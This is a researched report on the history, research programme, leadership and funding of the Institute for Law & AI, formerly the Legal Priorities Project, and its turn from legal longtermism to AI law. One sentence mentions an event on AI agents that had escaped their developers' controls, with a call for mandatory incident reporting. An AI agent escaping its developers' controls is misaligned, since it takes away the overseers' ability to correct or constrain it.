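# The Institute for Law & AI and its origins in the Legal Priorities Project

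## What the Institute for Law & AI is and what it works on

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a nonprofit research organisation whose lawyers study how legal systems should deal with artificial intelligence, especially the most capable systems. They publish legal analysis, advise legislatures and regulators, and run fellowships and conferences that bring other lawyers into the field. Its two main hubs are in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. Researchers at Harvard started it as the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) to ask which legal questions matter most for the long-term future, and later narrowed its focus to AI alone.

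On paper, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is still Legal Priorities Inc. Charity Navigator's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a profile on a site that rates American charities, lists it under that name with a Boston address and 501(c)(3) status. That section of the US tax code exempts charities from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. In exchange, the charities may lobby only to a limited extent, may not support candidates for office, and must file a public yearly return, Form 990. ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* gives the figures from the returns for 2020 to 2024. LawAI fills in the forms itself, but under penalty of perjury, so they are a more reliable record than its publicity.

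The organisation's history raises the questions of why a project with several causes settled on one, what its lawyers have concluded about what governments can and should do about AI, who funded the work, and who in government used it. The last question is the hardest to answer from outside. LawAI calls itself a "go-to resource" for policymakers on its website's "about" page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, but much of the public evidence for that kind of claim also comes from LawAI.

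### Three teams

LawAI divides its researchers into US Law and Policy, EU Law, and Legal Frontiers teams. The first two work on existing laws and laws that legislators are now debating. Legal Frontiers works on proposals for problems its members expect to arise later.

LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes the US team's three lines of research. The first is on institutions and procedures: what powers regulators already have to make rules, gather information, check compliance and enforce the law, and what further powers they would need. The team reasons that nobody can predict well what future AI systems will do, so regulators should be equipped to work out better answers over time. The second is on computing power as a target for regulation. The third is on liability and insurance. Most regulation sets requirements before anything goes wrong, whereas liability makes a company pay afterwards,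 and the prospect of paying gives the company and its insurer a reason to take care. The team asks how far existing liability law would create this incentive for AI companies, and where it would leave gaps. It also drafts model bills, reviews other people's proposals and briefs legislative staff.

In Europe, the institute studies a single statute, the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 with 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes. The EU Law team concentrates on the chapter about general-purpose AI models, the Act's category for broadly capable models, and on the chapters about enforcement. Extra duties apply to models in this category that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The team's largest product is the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, a joint project with the University of Cambridge that explains the law provision by provision, as legal commentaries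 do. According to LawAI's (2026) launch announcement, the commentary sets out the competing readings where the text is ambiguous, and contributors who favour one reading have to say so.

The Legal Frontiers team has the loosest brief. Its best-known idea is law-following AI, which means designing AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to refuse actions that would break specified laws. Earlier it produced Chips for Peace, a framework for international AI governance. In a newer line of work, Automated Governance, the team studies how governments and the companies they regulate could hand routine regulatory tasks to AI. It has also published a list of subjects it might take up and would be glad to see others take up first, including the regulation of AI models that a company uses only internally. Cullen O'Keefe, the director of research, expects most of the team's effect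 to come through outside scholars who refine its ideas, which partly explains why a small research group puts so much effort into workshops.

The division is less clear-cut in practice. Christoph Winter, the director, co-wrote the main article on law-following AI, a paper on computing thresholds, and the 2026 essay on "radical optionality", LawAI's strategy of avoiding heavy regulation now while quickly building the capacity to act later.

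LawAI says that it has no party affiliation and works with people across political lines. Its paper on automated compliance gives some support to this claim, since its two authors place themselves on generally opposite sides of the debate over regulation, one favouring significant intervention and the other a lighter hand, at least for now. Being non-partisan does not rule out supporting particular laws, however. In August 2026 LawAI and a centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held an event on AI agents that had escaped their developers' controls. There, Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's US work, called for mandatory reporting of such incidents because, in his view, companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient.

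### Staff and leadership

LawAI reported 28 staff at the end of 2025, up from 20 a year earlier, and planned to grow by another 50% during 2026. By about the middle of 2026, it had grown little. A copy of its *Team* page from around then lists 33 people, or 29 without the four professors in visiting or non-resident posts. The annual report's list has 28 people without the three who held such posts at the time, which matches the reported total. Hiring in the second half of 2026 may have changed the staff count.

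Winter co-founded the organisation, still directs it, and is also Assistant Professor of Law and AI at the University of Cambridge. O'Keefe, a Harvard-trained lawyer, previously led a policy team at OpenAI. Arnold also studied law at Harvard and then clerked for a federal appeals judge. He was Director of US Policy in 2025 and Managing Director of US Law & Policy by August 2026, according to his LawAI profile, *Mackenzie Arnold*. Emily Gillett was interim director of the EU team when LawAI wrote its annual report, and the mid-2026 page still listed her as interim.

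The board had four members at the time of the annual report. Three of them had founded the project: Winter, Eric Martínez of the University of Chicago Law School, and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. Freund appears in older documents as Jonas Schuett. The fourth member, Robert Trager, directs an AI governance institute at Oxford and joined in April 2024, according to the tax filings that ProPublica publishes. The founders therefore hold a majority on the board that oversees the director, who is one of them. This is common in young nonprofits, but it limits the outside scrutiny the board provides.

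### From Harvard to the present

LawAI began as an idea, then formed a team, and then became a legal entity. Documents give different founding dates because they count from different stages.

- Autumn 2018. The idea comes up in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good.
- 2019. Winter and Martínez launch the project at Harvard, with help from O'Keefe and Freund. The project itself later put its inception in late 2019.
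- 2020. The founders register a 501(c)(3), and on 30 August the Legal Priorities Project introduces itself in public, on a discussion site for effective altruists. Its first tax return covers this year.
- January 2021. The Legal Priorities Project publishes a research agenda. AI is one of its four focus areas, next to synthetic biology, institutional design and "meta-research".
- 2022 to 2023. The project turns towards AI. In its annual report for 2022, which came out in May 2023, the Legal Priorities Project announced that AI risk would become more central and that it would pay more attention to US law. It had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff that January.
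- By August 2024. The new name is in use, as the edit history of EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry shows.
- 2024 to 2026. The organisation grows quickly. Yearly spending went from about $1.1 million in 2023 to $5.1 million in 2025. In early 2026 it began its first winter fellowship, launched the *Cambridge Commentary* and published the essay on radical optionality, and it was setting up legal entities in the UK and the EU.

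### Models and computing power

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. A model at the frontier one year can be ordinary the next, so the term is awkward to use in a statute that will stay in force for decades.

Computing power offers one way around the problem. Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. All of this is arithmetic, and people in the field use "compute" to mean both the amount of arithmetic and the hardware that performs it. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹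 × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations.

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at such a number. If a law put duties on the developer of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the model in the example would fall below the threshold. Training it on twice as much data would raise the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the duties would apply.

LawAI argues that compute suits regulators better than data and algorithms, the other two main ingredients of AI, because regulators can detect and count it, suppliers can deny it to buyers, and unusually few companies control the chip supply chain. But compute is an input, so it indicates only indirectly what a model can do. Developers might also find ways to stay under a compute threshold, and the US team lists resistance to circumvention among its open research questions.

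### Who may regulate in the United States

An American federal agency has only the powers that the law gives it, which in practice means powers that Congress has delegated by statute. Lawyers call this statutory authority. Congress often delegates in broad terms. For instance, it has told the Federal Trade Commission to prevent unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission applies those words to products that nobody had imagined when Congress wrote them. To make a binding rule, an agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version. A company that objects can sue, and a court decides whether the statute authorizes the rule.

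The reach of agencies' legal authority has become harder to predict. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court looks for clear authorisation from Congress before it lets an agency decide a matter of great economic or political significance, and rules for frontier AI could well count as one. The Legal Priorities Project listed the doctrine among its US topics in 2023. A president can direct agencies through an executive order, but the order cannot give them powers beyond those in the Constitution and statutes. Much therefore depends on whether older laws, written for other purposes, cover AI.

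Several states have passed AI laws. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can preempt expressly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate some subject, or a court can infer preemption because a state law conflicts with a federal one. When Congress preempts state laws without setting a federal standard, companies face fewer rules in total, so the argument over who should regulate AI is often also an argument over whether anyone should. In 2025, a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation, and later an executive order from President Trump against state AI laws, made the issue urgent and gave LawAI's US team some of its busiest months.

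### The long-term future and its funders

Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what we do today can make their lives better or worse. Critics dispute all three claims, but the last is perhaps the most troublesome for lawyers, because it is very hard to foresee what a statute will do in fifty years, let alone five thousand.

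This is one reason longtermists pay so much attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The effects of most policies fade or get lost among other causes, but extinction is permanent, so preventing it would affect the far future in a way that requires no detailed forecast. The founders of LPP accepted this reasoning, and the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry still describes the organisation as aiming to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI's own mission statement now refers to "security, welfare, and the rule of law".

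In their essay on radical optionality, Winter and Charlie Bullock ask the reader to accept a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most of the people at stake on that timescale are already alive, so someone can worry about advanced AI without being a longtermist.

Several funders close to effective altruism have paid for research of this kind. Open Philanthropy, whose name causes the most confusion, now calls itself Coefficient Giving. It recommends grants largely from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The same grant can appear under the old name in older documents and the new name in newer databases. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship* lists a grant to LPP under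 Coefficient Giving, although the grantmaker adopted that name only after LPP had become LawAI.

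## The Legal Priorities Project's first research programme

Christoph Winter led the Legal Priorities Project from the start. In its August 2020 launch post, the project named three other founding members: Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI and GovAI, Eric Martínez of MIT, and Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) of Goethe University Frankfurt. Winter held positions at Harvard and ITAM, a university in Mexico City. He and Martínez met at Harvard Law School, according to LawAI.

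Sources date the project to 2018, when the idea arose, 2019, when the team formed, or 2020, when it became a charity. By the time of the launch post, the founders had held a seminar at the law school and organised a first summer research fellowship. They were also considering founding a centre at a leading American or British law school within two years, but the organisation has stayed independent.

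### The research agenda of January 2021

The founders wanted to start a new field, "legal priorities research". On its website, as quoted by the legal research blog beSpacific, the project split the field into two levels. "Meta-level" research would work out which problems legal researchers should study, and "object-level" research would study them. *Legal Priorities Research*, a January 2021 agenda by Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues, expanded on this outline. It has three parts: a case for choosing legal research topics deliberately, a set of current focus areas, and two areas for later.

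The first part argues that setting priorities in legal research is both important and neglected. Winter explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). He said that legal scholars should choose their questions from first principles and evidence, and should be explicit about their assumptions. He also said that the aim was to use law to solve the biggest problems in the world, rather than to solve the biggest problems within law. On this view, a doctrinal puzzle that has occupied hundreds of professors could rank below a question about synthetic biology that hardly any lawyer has studied.

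The philosophical basis was longtermism. Winter described the field as applied global priorities research, which draws on philosophy and economics to ask where effort does the most good. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, opened its agenda with a "longtermism paradigm" that starts from how vast the future could be. But Winter said that prioritising does not require longtermism. A scholar who cares only about people alive today could follow the same procedure and end up working on prison conditions or malaria. The choice of topics therefore depends heavily on a moral premise that the method does not supply.

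The team looked for problems that were important, neglected and tractable, meaning that legal work could make a difference to them. It considered nuclear security, for example, but thought the subject might be less neglected than the others on its list. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, drew on 53 interviews and an ethnography of the project. He called its approach the "priorities methodology", in which lawyers use formal procedures to choose first their goals and then their strategies, and try to keep cognitive biases out of both choices. Bliss regards this as an innovation in social-change lawyering, but one that is hard to reconcile with building a broad movement. People usually join a movement for a cause they already care about, and a ranking exercise may favour a different one. His account is the most detailed there is, but he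 was not a detached observer, since he spent a year in residence at the project and it listed his article among its own research.

The agenda's second part covers AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. Four months earlier, the list of focus areas at launch had included extreme climate change but not meta-research. Climate change returned to the agenda in 2022, when Daniel Bertram wrote a new chapter on it.

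In the AI research that followed, O'Keefe asked whether American competition law would let engineers agree among themselves not to build unsafe systems. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to withhold a product as illegal in itself, but they have sometimes judged professional standards more leniently, by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. O'Keefe concluded that a professional body for AI engineers could plausibly argue for the lenient test, but did not predict that it would win. In biology, Laurens Prins conducted a survey for an internal report on legal strategies, asking experts from science, public health, law and other fields which risk factors, objectives and actors mattered most.

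The main work on institutions was a study of constitutions, *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler 2021). Araujo and Koessler reviewed every national constitution ever written and found that 81 of the 196 in force, or 41%, mentioned future generations. The trend began in the early 1990s. They also examined whether the clauses had any effect, with less encouraging results. In his interview, Winter cited two examples from the study, Nigeria and South Sudan, which both wrote funds for future generations into their constitutions but never created them. He added that the average constitution lasts only about 16 years, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use constitutional amendments to protect people a thousand years from now.

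The agenda's third part covered space governance and animal law as areas for further engagement. Andrew Stawasz and Jeff Sebo, who both co-wrote the agenda, later argued that lawyers were wrong to discuss animals and the long-term future separately. Giuliana Rotola, another co-author, spoke in 2022 about preserving outer space for future generations.

### Asking people what the law should protect

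The project's most distinctive research was in experimental jurisprudence, the use of surveys and psychological experiments to study how people think about law. Martínez and Winter ran most of this research. They suspected that longtermists were wasting effort trying to persuade people of principles that most people already held.

Their largest expert study surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people living in three future periods, animals, the environment and AI. For people living more than 100 years from now, the desired score was about three times the perceived current one and roughly equal to the protection respondents thought people alive today already have. No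 other group had a larger gap between the two scores.

In Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), Martínez and Winter reported that 74.5% of the academics surveyed thought there were feasible and predictable legal ways to influence the world at least 100 years ahead, and 40.9% thought so for 1,000 years. More than half saw some legal basis for letting people of the far future sue in at least some cases, as Riley Harris notes in a summary of the paper, although no court has ever allowed it. About 84% thought law could help with climate change, but only 56% thought it could help with AI, the lowest figure for any risk in the survey. The project nevertheless later chose to work only on AI.

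One result shows how much such percentages depend on the wording of the question. In Harris's account, 55% of respondents thought environmental law could help people in the very distant future, but only 41% thought law in general could. These results are inconsistent, because anything environmental law can achieve, law can achieve. Winter and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific claim more likely than the general claim that contains it.

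The sample is another reason for caution. According to Harris, 88.6% of respondents were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. Academics who worry about future generations may also have been more likely to respond. However, Martínez and Winter found the same pattern among conservatives and in another survey of 1,061 American adults. Only about a third of those adults would let a sentient AI (one that could feel pleasure or pain) sue or count as a legal person in at least some cases, so they were not simply approving everything put to them.

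*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) took the question beyond mostly English-speaking countries, surveying 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents widely favoured more legal protection for future people, and legal personhood and standing for at least some of them. In some lawmaking scenarios, they put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive today. The range of languages and legal traditions is a strength of the study, but it included no low-income countries, and poorer people might well weigh present needs against future ones differently.

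That third finding matters because the 0-to-100 ratings involve no trade-off. A respondent could raise every group's score at once, and the legal academics also wanted more protection for people alive today, foreigners and animals. Surveys about priorities show less enthusiasm. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies on preventing human extinction, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend far more on prevention, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while participants thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention should be the highest priority.

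Martínez and Winter went further than their data when they called legal longtermism "a democratic mandate". Voters give a mandate when they choose a programme knowing what they would have to give up for it, and no one in the main survey had to give anything up. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter 2023) makes the more modest claim that experts and laypeople widely endorse the abstract principle that law can and should protect the long-term future much more than it does. The evidence supports the part about "should". Whether law can do this is a factual question about the distant future, and a professor's belief about it is weak evidence because no professor has been able to check such a belief against the outcome.

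Courts often read an undefined term in a statute in its ordinary sense, so a survey of what people mean by the term can be evidence of what the statute means. In another study, "The ordinary meaning of existential risk", Martínez and Winter therefore asked how people understand and use the phrase and how lawmakers might take account of that. The study was under review when the Legal Priorities Project published its annual report for 2022. By then Congress had defined the phrase in one law, so ordinary usage would not determine its meaning there. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Researchers in the field usually use the phrase more broadly, to include outcomes such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, which the Act's definition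 excludes.

The team also planned experiments to test the effects of laws rather than opinions about them. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski wanted to give real judges the same cases about catastrophic risk but assign different laws to different groups. If the groups decided differently, the laws would be the likely cause. The experiments would still differ from real cases, because the judges would face no government, press or appeal court.

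### A writing competition and the Maastricht Principles

In 2022 the project ran a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis could take account of existential and catastrophic risks. American agencies use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a regulation is worth having, and they discount future benefits. At a discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B/(1 + r)ᵗ today. At a rate of 3%, preventing $1 trillion of damage 500 years from now is worth only about $380,000 today. Analysts also have to multiply each harm by its probability, and nobody has a reliable probability for a catastrophe that has never happened.

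The judges were Benjamin Eidelson of Harvard Law School, Arden Rowell of the University of Illinois and Rich Theroux, a retired economist from the White House office that reviews regulations. They did not see authors' names, and the project's staff took no part in the judging. Six papers won between $2,500 and $30,000. Alasdair Phillips-Robins took first prize with a paper on catastrophic risk and agency analysis that grew out of his 2021 fellowship at the project. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established law professors, shared second. The project admitted in its annual report that bad timing and coordination problems might limit the competition's effect. It returned to the subject, and LawAI lists a June 2023 comment on proposed changes to federal cost-benefit analysis.

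The project also tried to influence international law. In the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, human rights experts set out what states already owe to people not yet born. The principles do not bind governments, but courts and campaigners can cite them. According to the project's annual report, they bring together existing duties that bear on existential risk, such as forecasting, early warning and reducing risks from nuclear weapons, biological weapons and unaligned AI. The project reported that its research had informed the principles, and that it had also analysed a British bill on the wellbeing of future generations and a planned UN declaration. It had not published any of this research when the report came out, so outsiders cannot tell which passages of the principles, if any, it helped to shape.

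### Objections to legal longtermism

In June 2022 about 30 researchers met in Hamburg for a conference on longtermism and the law, which Winter's group organised with Amal Sethi of the University of Hamburg. That August Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law, published a selection of the papers as a symposium. Most contributors were sympathetic, but several raised problems that the project needed to answer.

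The bluntest objection came from a pseudonymous commenter, who argued that legislators cannot foresee the distant future and so cannot define what would violate a duty to it. In the commenter's view, they end up writing mission statements that courts can hardly enforce, such as Article 20a of the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations. The commenter saw law as a way of judging what has already happened.

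Winter had answered part of this a year earlier in his podcast interview. Criminal law already punishes people for creating risks. An arsonist may get a heavier sentence if someone was inside the house, even if that person escapes unhurt, and may be punished for the danger even if the house turns out to have been empty. Winter suggested that the same logic might apply to developing transformative AI without making sure it will not go horribly wrong. This is a good reply to the claim that law only looks backwards, but it is less helpful on the problem of foresight. The dangers of a house fire are well understood, whereas experts disagree about what advanced AI would do and how likely the worst outcomes are.

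Winter and the reader also disagreed about Germany. Winter named the German and Brazilian constitutions as examples of the strongest protection in practice, and guessed that the best strategy was tying the rights of future people to the rights of people alive now. The German Constitutional Court's 2021 Neubauer decision supports him to some extent. The court relied partly on Article 20a when it found the country's climate law partly unconstitutional, so the article is more than a mission statement. But the successful complainants were living people, many of them young, and the harm was a few decades away.

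In *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Christoph Bublitz and Winter proposed that when the law allows a court several acceptable answers, it should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. Winter argued for working through courts on the grounds that future people cannot vote and have no lobby, and that courts in liberal democracies protect those who lose out in politics. However, the rule would leave judges to predict which answer would be best for humanity, and they have no special skill at that. Its scope is also broader than it sounds, because the cases that reach the highest courts tend to be those in which the law is unclear.

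Bertram addressed legitimacy in Verfassungsblog's *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (2022), proposing that courts may rule on future harm when doing so preserves choice. Oren Perez, another contributor, pointed to the tension between binding future governments to a long-term plan and letting each generation decide for itself. Bertram's condition eases that tension for some of the project's aims more than for others. Preventing extinction plainly preserves choice, since extinction would leave no one to choose. Writing today's idea of a good future into a constitution may well reduce choice, and the pseudonymous reader made a similar point, citing how far moral views on homosexuality and drugs have shifted.

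In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that the dominant approach in existential risk studies is undemocratic for a field that claims to speak for humanity. They say it defines existential risk as the loss of huge amounts of future value, based on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Cremer and Kemp could accept all the results of the project's surveys, by Martínez and Winter, and still hold this objection, because the surveys test a much weaker idea. Someone can want the law to protect people in the year 2200 without believing that failing to create trillions of future lives would be a catastrophe.

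Critics also say that concern for the far future draws attention away from present injustice. One advocate Bliss interviewed answered that the movement is "a continuation of social justice" because it tries to preserve everything that other movements care about. The two concerns sometimes coincide. Mark Eccleston-Turner, for example, argued in the symposium that the world cannot prepare for the next pandemic without fixing current inequalities in global health. But lawyers' time is limited, and the project chose its work by ranking problems and taking those at the top. This method leaves some problems out, so the project has to answer its critics by defending its ranking.

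## Why the project narrowed to AI and changed its name

The Legal Priorities Project soon revised its ranking, and it explained the turn towards AI in its annual report for 2022. It published the report less than two months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the report reflects the team's thinking that spring more than its thinking in 2022.

The founders had left room for such a change. In its 2020 launch post, the Legal Priorities Project defined its mission as legal research on the world's most pressing problems and added that this "currently" led it to focus on protecting future generations.

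### The reasons given in 2023

The most far-reaching reason was that the team now expected transformative AI much sooner, which it admitted it had not foreseen two and a half years earlier. If such systems are only a few years away, research that takes decades to be useful loses much of its value. The team therefore prioritized AI over work on other existential risks, including biosecurity. It also turned towards US law because it thought an American company was more likely to build the first such system if timelines were short. It planned to write more reports and primers, which reach officials faster than journal articles.

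The project's list of American topics included the major questions doctrine, the First Amendment, the regulation of computing power, and Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The project had too few people for this work and hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in US law, and perhaps another with experience drafting legislation.

The team had also noticed that lawyers and policymakers took AI more seriously after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It saw this as both an opportunity and a danger, because officials might grasp how powerful AI was but ignore misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and then lock in bad policies. Meanwhile, researchers increasingly agreed on some measures worth taking, such as safety evaluations. Both developments favoured legal work on specific interventions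 over theory, since officials were ready to act and lawyers had concrete proposals to examine.

The project had two other reasons to move away from its earlier work. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to longtermist causes, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The project reported that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work. It also believed it had presented legal protection for future generations as common sense so successfully that further research would bring diminishing returns. It therefore decided not to start major new projects on general protection for future generations and to do fewer studies that had partly served to build a field, such as its surveys of law professors.

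The claim about diminishing returns is the least convincing of these reasons. Although another survey showing that people favour protecting future generations would have added little, it was still an open question whether law can protect them in practice. The project was now giving up research on that question except where it concerned particular risks.

The project's output only partly followed the new plan. In November 2023, *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) presented 283 pages of literature reviews. One covers 55 analogies used for AI, and another collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. The reports were about AI, as planned, but they survey the field and give officials little to act on.

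Mackenzie Arnold's statement to the US Senate the same month came closer to the plan. In *AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) recommended that Congress make clear that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. He also wanted developers to be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. He did not appeal to existential risk or future generations in the main text.

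### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

The annual report also introduced an idea about how to judge laws, called the Most Important Case Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, most of a law's net effect on society may come from how well it deals with a few extremely important cases, rather than how well it suits cases on average. A "case" here is any situation the law affects, whether or not it reaches a court.

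Suppose a legislature has to choose between two AI bills, each of which would apply to 10,000 routine disputes over ten years. Bill A saves $100,000 per dispute, or $1 billion in total. Bill B costs $20,000 per dispute, or $200 million in total, but it also cuts the probability of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage by 0.01 percentage points. That cut is worth 0.0001 × $100 trillion, or $10 billion. Bill B's expected net benefit is therefore $8.8 billion higher than Bill A's, although it does worse in every routine dispute.

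This result depends on a very small change in probability that nobody can measure. If Bill B cut the probability by only 0.001 points, its net benefit would be $800 million and Bill A would be the better choice. If Bill B raised the probability by 0.01 points, perhaps by driving development to less careful companies, it would do $10.2 billion of harm.

The team wanted to try forecasting how laws would affect specific disaster scenarios. It also proposed asking judges, policymakers or ordinary people how they would interpret a law's main terms before it was enacted, so that drafters could choose words that would work as intended in an emergency. This would have put Martínez and Winter's survey methods to a new use. The Legal Priorities Project admitted that forecasting laws' effects was difficult and that the hypothesis might "fail entirely".

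In a footnote, the team added that its reasoning relied on longtermist cost-benefit analysis, without the usual discounting of future benefits. The two bills can be compared without that assumption, because the disaster would hurt people living in the near future. But if an analyst also counts everyone who might ever live, the harm in the extreme case becomes so large that the routine disputes hardly matter. The project was thus proposing a longtermist test for laws in the same document in which it moved away from longtermist topics. It treated how to persuade governments as a separate question.

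Even on longtermist assumptions, the extreme case may be less valuable than it seems. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In his simplest model, every century carries the same extinction risk r and has value v if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, or 4v if r is 20%. Removing all risk from the present century raises this to 5v, a gain of only v, because later centuries are as dangerous as before. The gain is astronomically large only if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad thinks is probably false.

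Another objection is that a law can have lasting effects without changing the risk of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but that the arguments for this view of the future are inadequate. This counts against the project's 2023 decision to give existential risk more weight relative to other ways of changing the long-term future.

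Courts work out what a statute means mostly in ordinary cases. Legislators may also repeal a law that causes trouble every day, so Bill B could be gone before the disaster arrives. Forecasters can account for this by including the chance that the law survives, but that gives them one more thing to guess.

The project expected to spend most of its research time on more traditional legal analysis anyway. Arnold's Senate statement covered extreme cases but also everyday questions, such as whether developers should be able to pass liability on to smaller companies by contract.

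### The new name and the changes in leadership

The Legal Priorities Project changed how it described its work before it changed its name. Early in 2023, it held a "Law & Longtermism" dinner for people attending an effective altruism conference near San Francisco. At the Boston conference later that year, it advertised a "Law & AI" dinner instead. *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* invited applications from people who wanted to mitigate existential risks from AI. The next year's call, *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship* (2024), was for people who wanted to address "risks from transformative artificial intelligence", without the word "existential".

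That call went out on 7 February 2024 and introduced the organisation as "LawAI (formerly the Legal Priorities Project)". The old name was still in use on 8 November 2023, when Arnold spoke at the Senate forum, according to the attendance list in Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Maas also used it when he announced his reports on 28 November. The organisation therefore probably changed its name in the ten weeks before the February call. The suggested citation in *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) pairs the new name with a November date, but LawAI may have updated that line later.

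The board changed at about the same time. At the start of 2023, two of its five members, Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, worked at OpenAI. Both left the board in September, according to the tax filings on ProPublica, which give no reason. Two months later, Arnold asked senators to make AI developers liable for a wide range of harms. Critics could easily have questioned the independence of that advice if two OpenAI employees had still been on the board. This may be one reason they left, but directors also leave because they change jobs or no longer have time. Robert Trager joined in April 2024, and Jonas Freund, who had left the project's staff for GovAI in 2022, went from secretary to chair.

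O'Keefe, one of the founders, soon returned as a salaried employee. Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*, relying on his LinkedIn profile, reported that he appeared to have resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and quoted him as wanting to pursue safe and beneficial AI "in an independent role". He had spent four and a half years at OpenAI in policy and legal jobs, according to his Lawfare author page. LawAI's 2024 filing lists him as director of research, and LawAI's profile, *Cullen O’Keefe*, now lists him as managing director of research.

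Others changed roles too. Arnold was on a judicial clerkship when the annual report appeared and had returned as head of strategy by November 2023. Alfredo Parra, who had run operations since at least 2021, stopped being chief of staff in May 2024.

### Ideas, money and reputation

The history on LawAI's "about" page is much shorter than the 2023 explanation. According to the page, the founders looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was "the highest-priority legal challenge of our time", and saw a gap in rigorous legal research on it. The page does not mention FTX, longtermism or funding. The project had already simplified its explanation somewhat in 2023. In *About The Legal Priorities Project*, a fellowship notice carried by the legal news site LatestLaws, it cited rapid progress towards transformative AI as the only development behind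 the shift.

The two accounts also differ on how far the change went. The project promised more focus on AI in its annual report, whereas the "about" page describes an exclusive focus. Shorter timelines are a good reason to give AI higher priority but a weaker reason to drop biosecurity altogether, especially for an organisation that had just surveyed experts on it.

The timing suggests that ideas played a real part in the shift to AI, which began in 2022. That year the project hired just one of 79 applicants for senior research posts, Matthijs Maas, a specialist in AI governance. By July he was publishing a series on AI strategy, four months before ChatGPT appeared and FTX collapsed. In a team with the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, one such hire makes a large difference to what gets studied.

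Money probably mattered more in the later decision to work only on AI. By July 2022 the project had received nearly $1.2 million from the FTX Future Fund, about three times the combined total from the two other funders listed in the EA Forum's entry. The public annual report does not name the Future Fund, but says that some large effective altruist grantmakers had scaled back. The project's income fell by a third in 2023, and it ran a deficit. Open Philanthropy paid for that summer's fellowship through its programme on AI risk, according to the grant text on Longterm Wiki. The small organisation therefore had a strong incentive to stop dividing its staff between subjects, which may explain why it dropped its work outside AI. Its income rose eightfold in 2024, after the change of name. The increase shows that funders liked the narrower organisation, but not that the founders narrowed it to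 please them.

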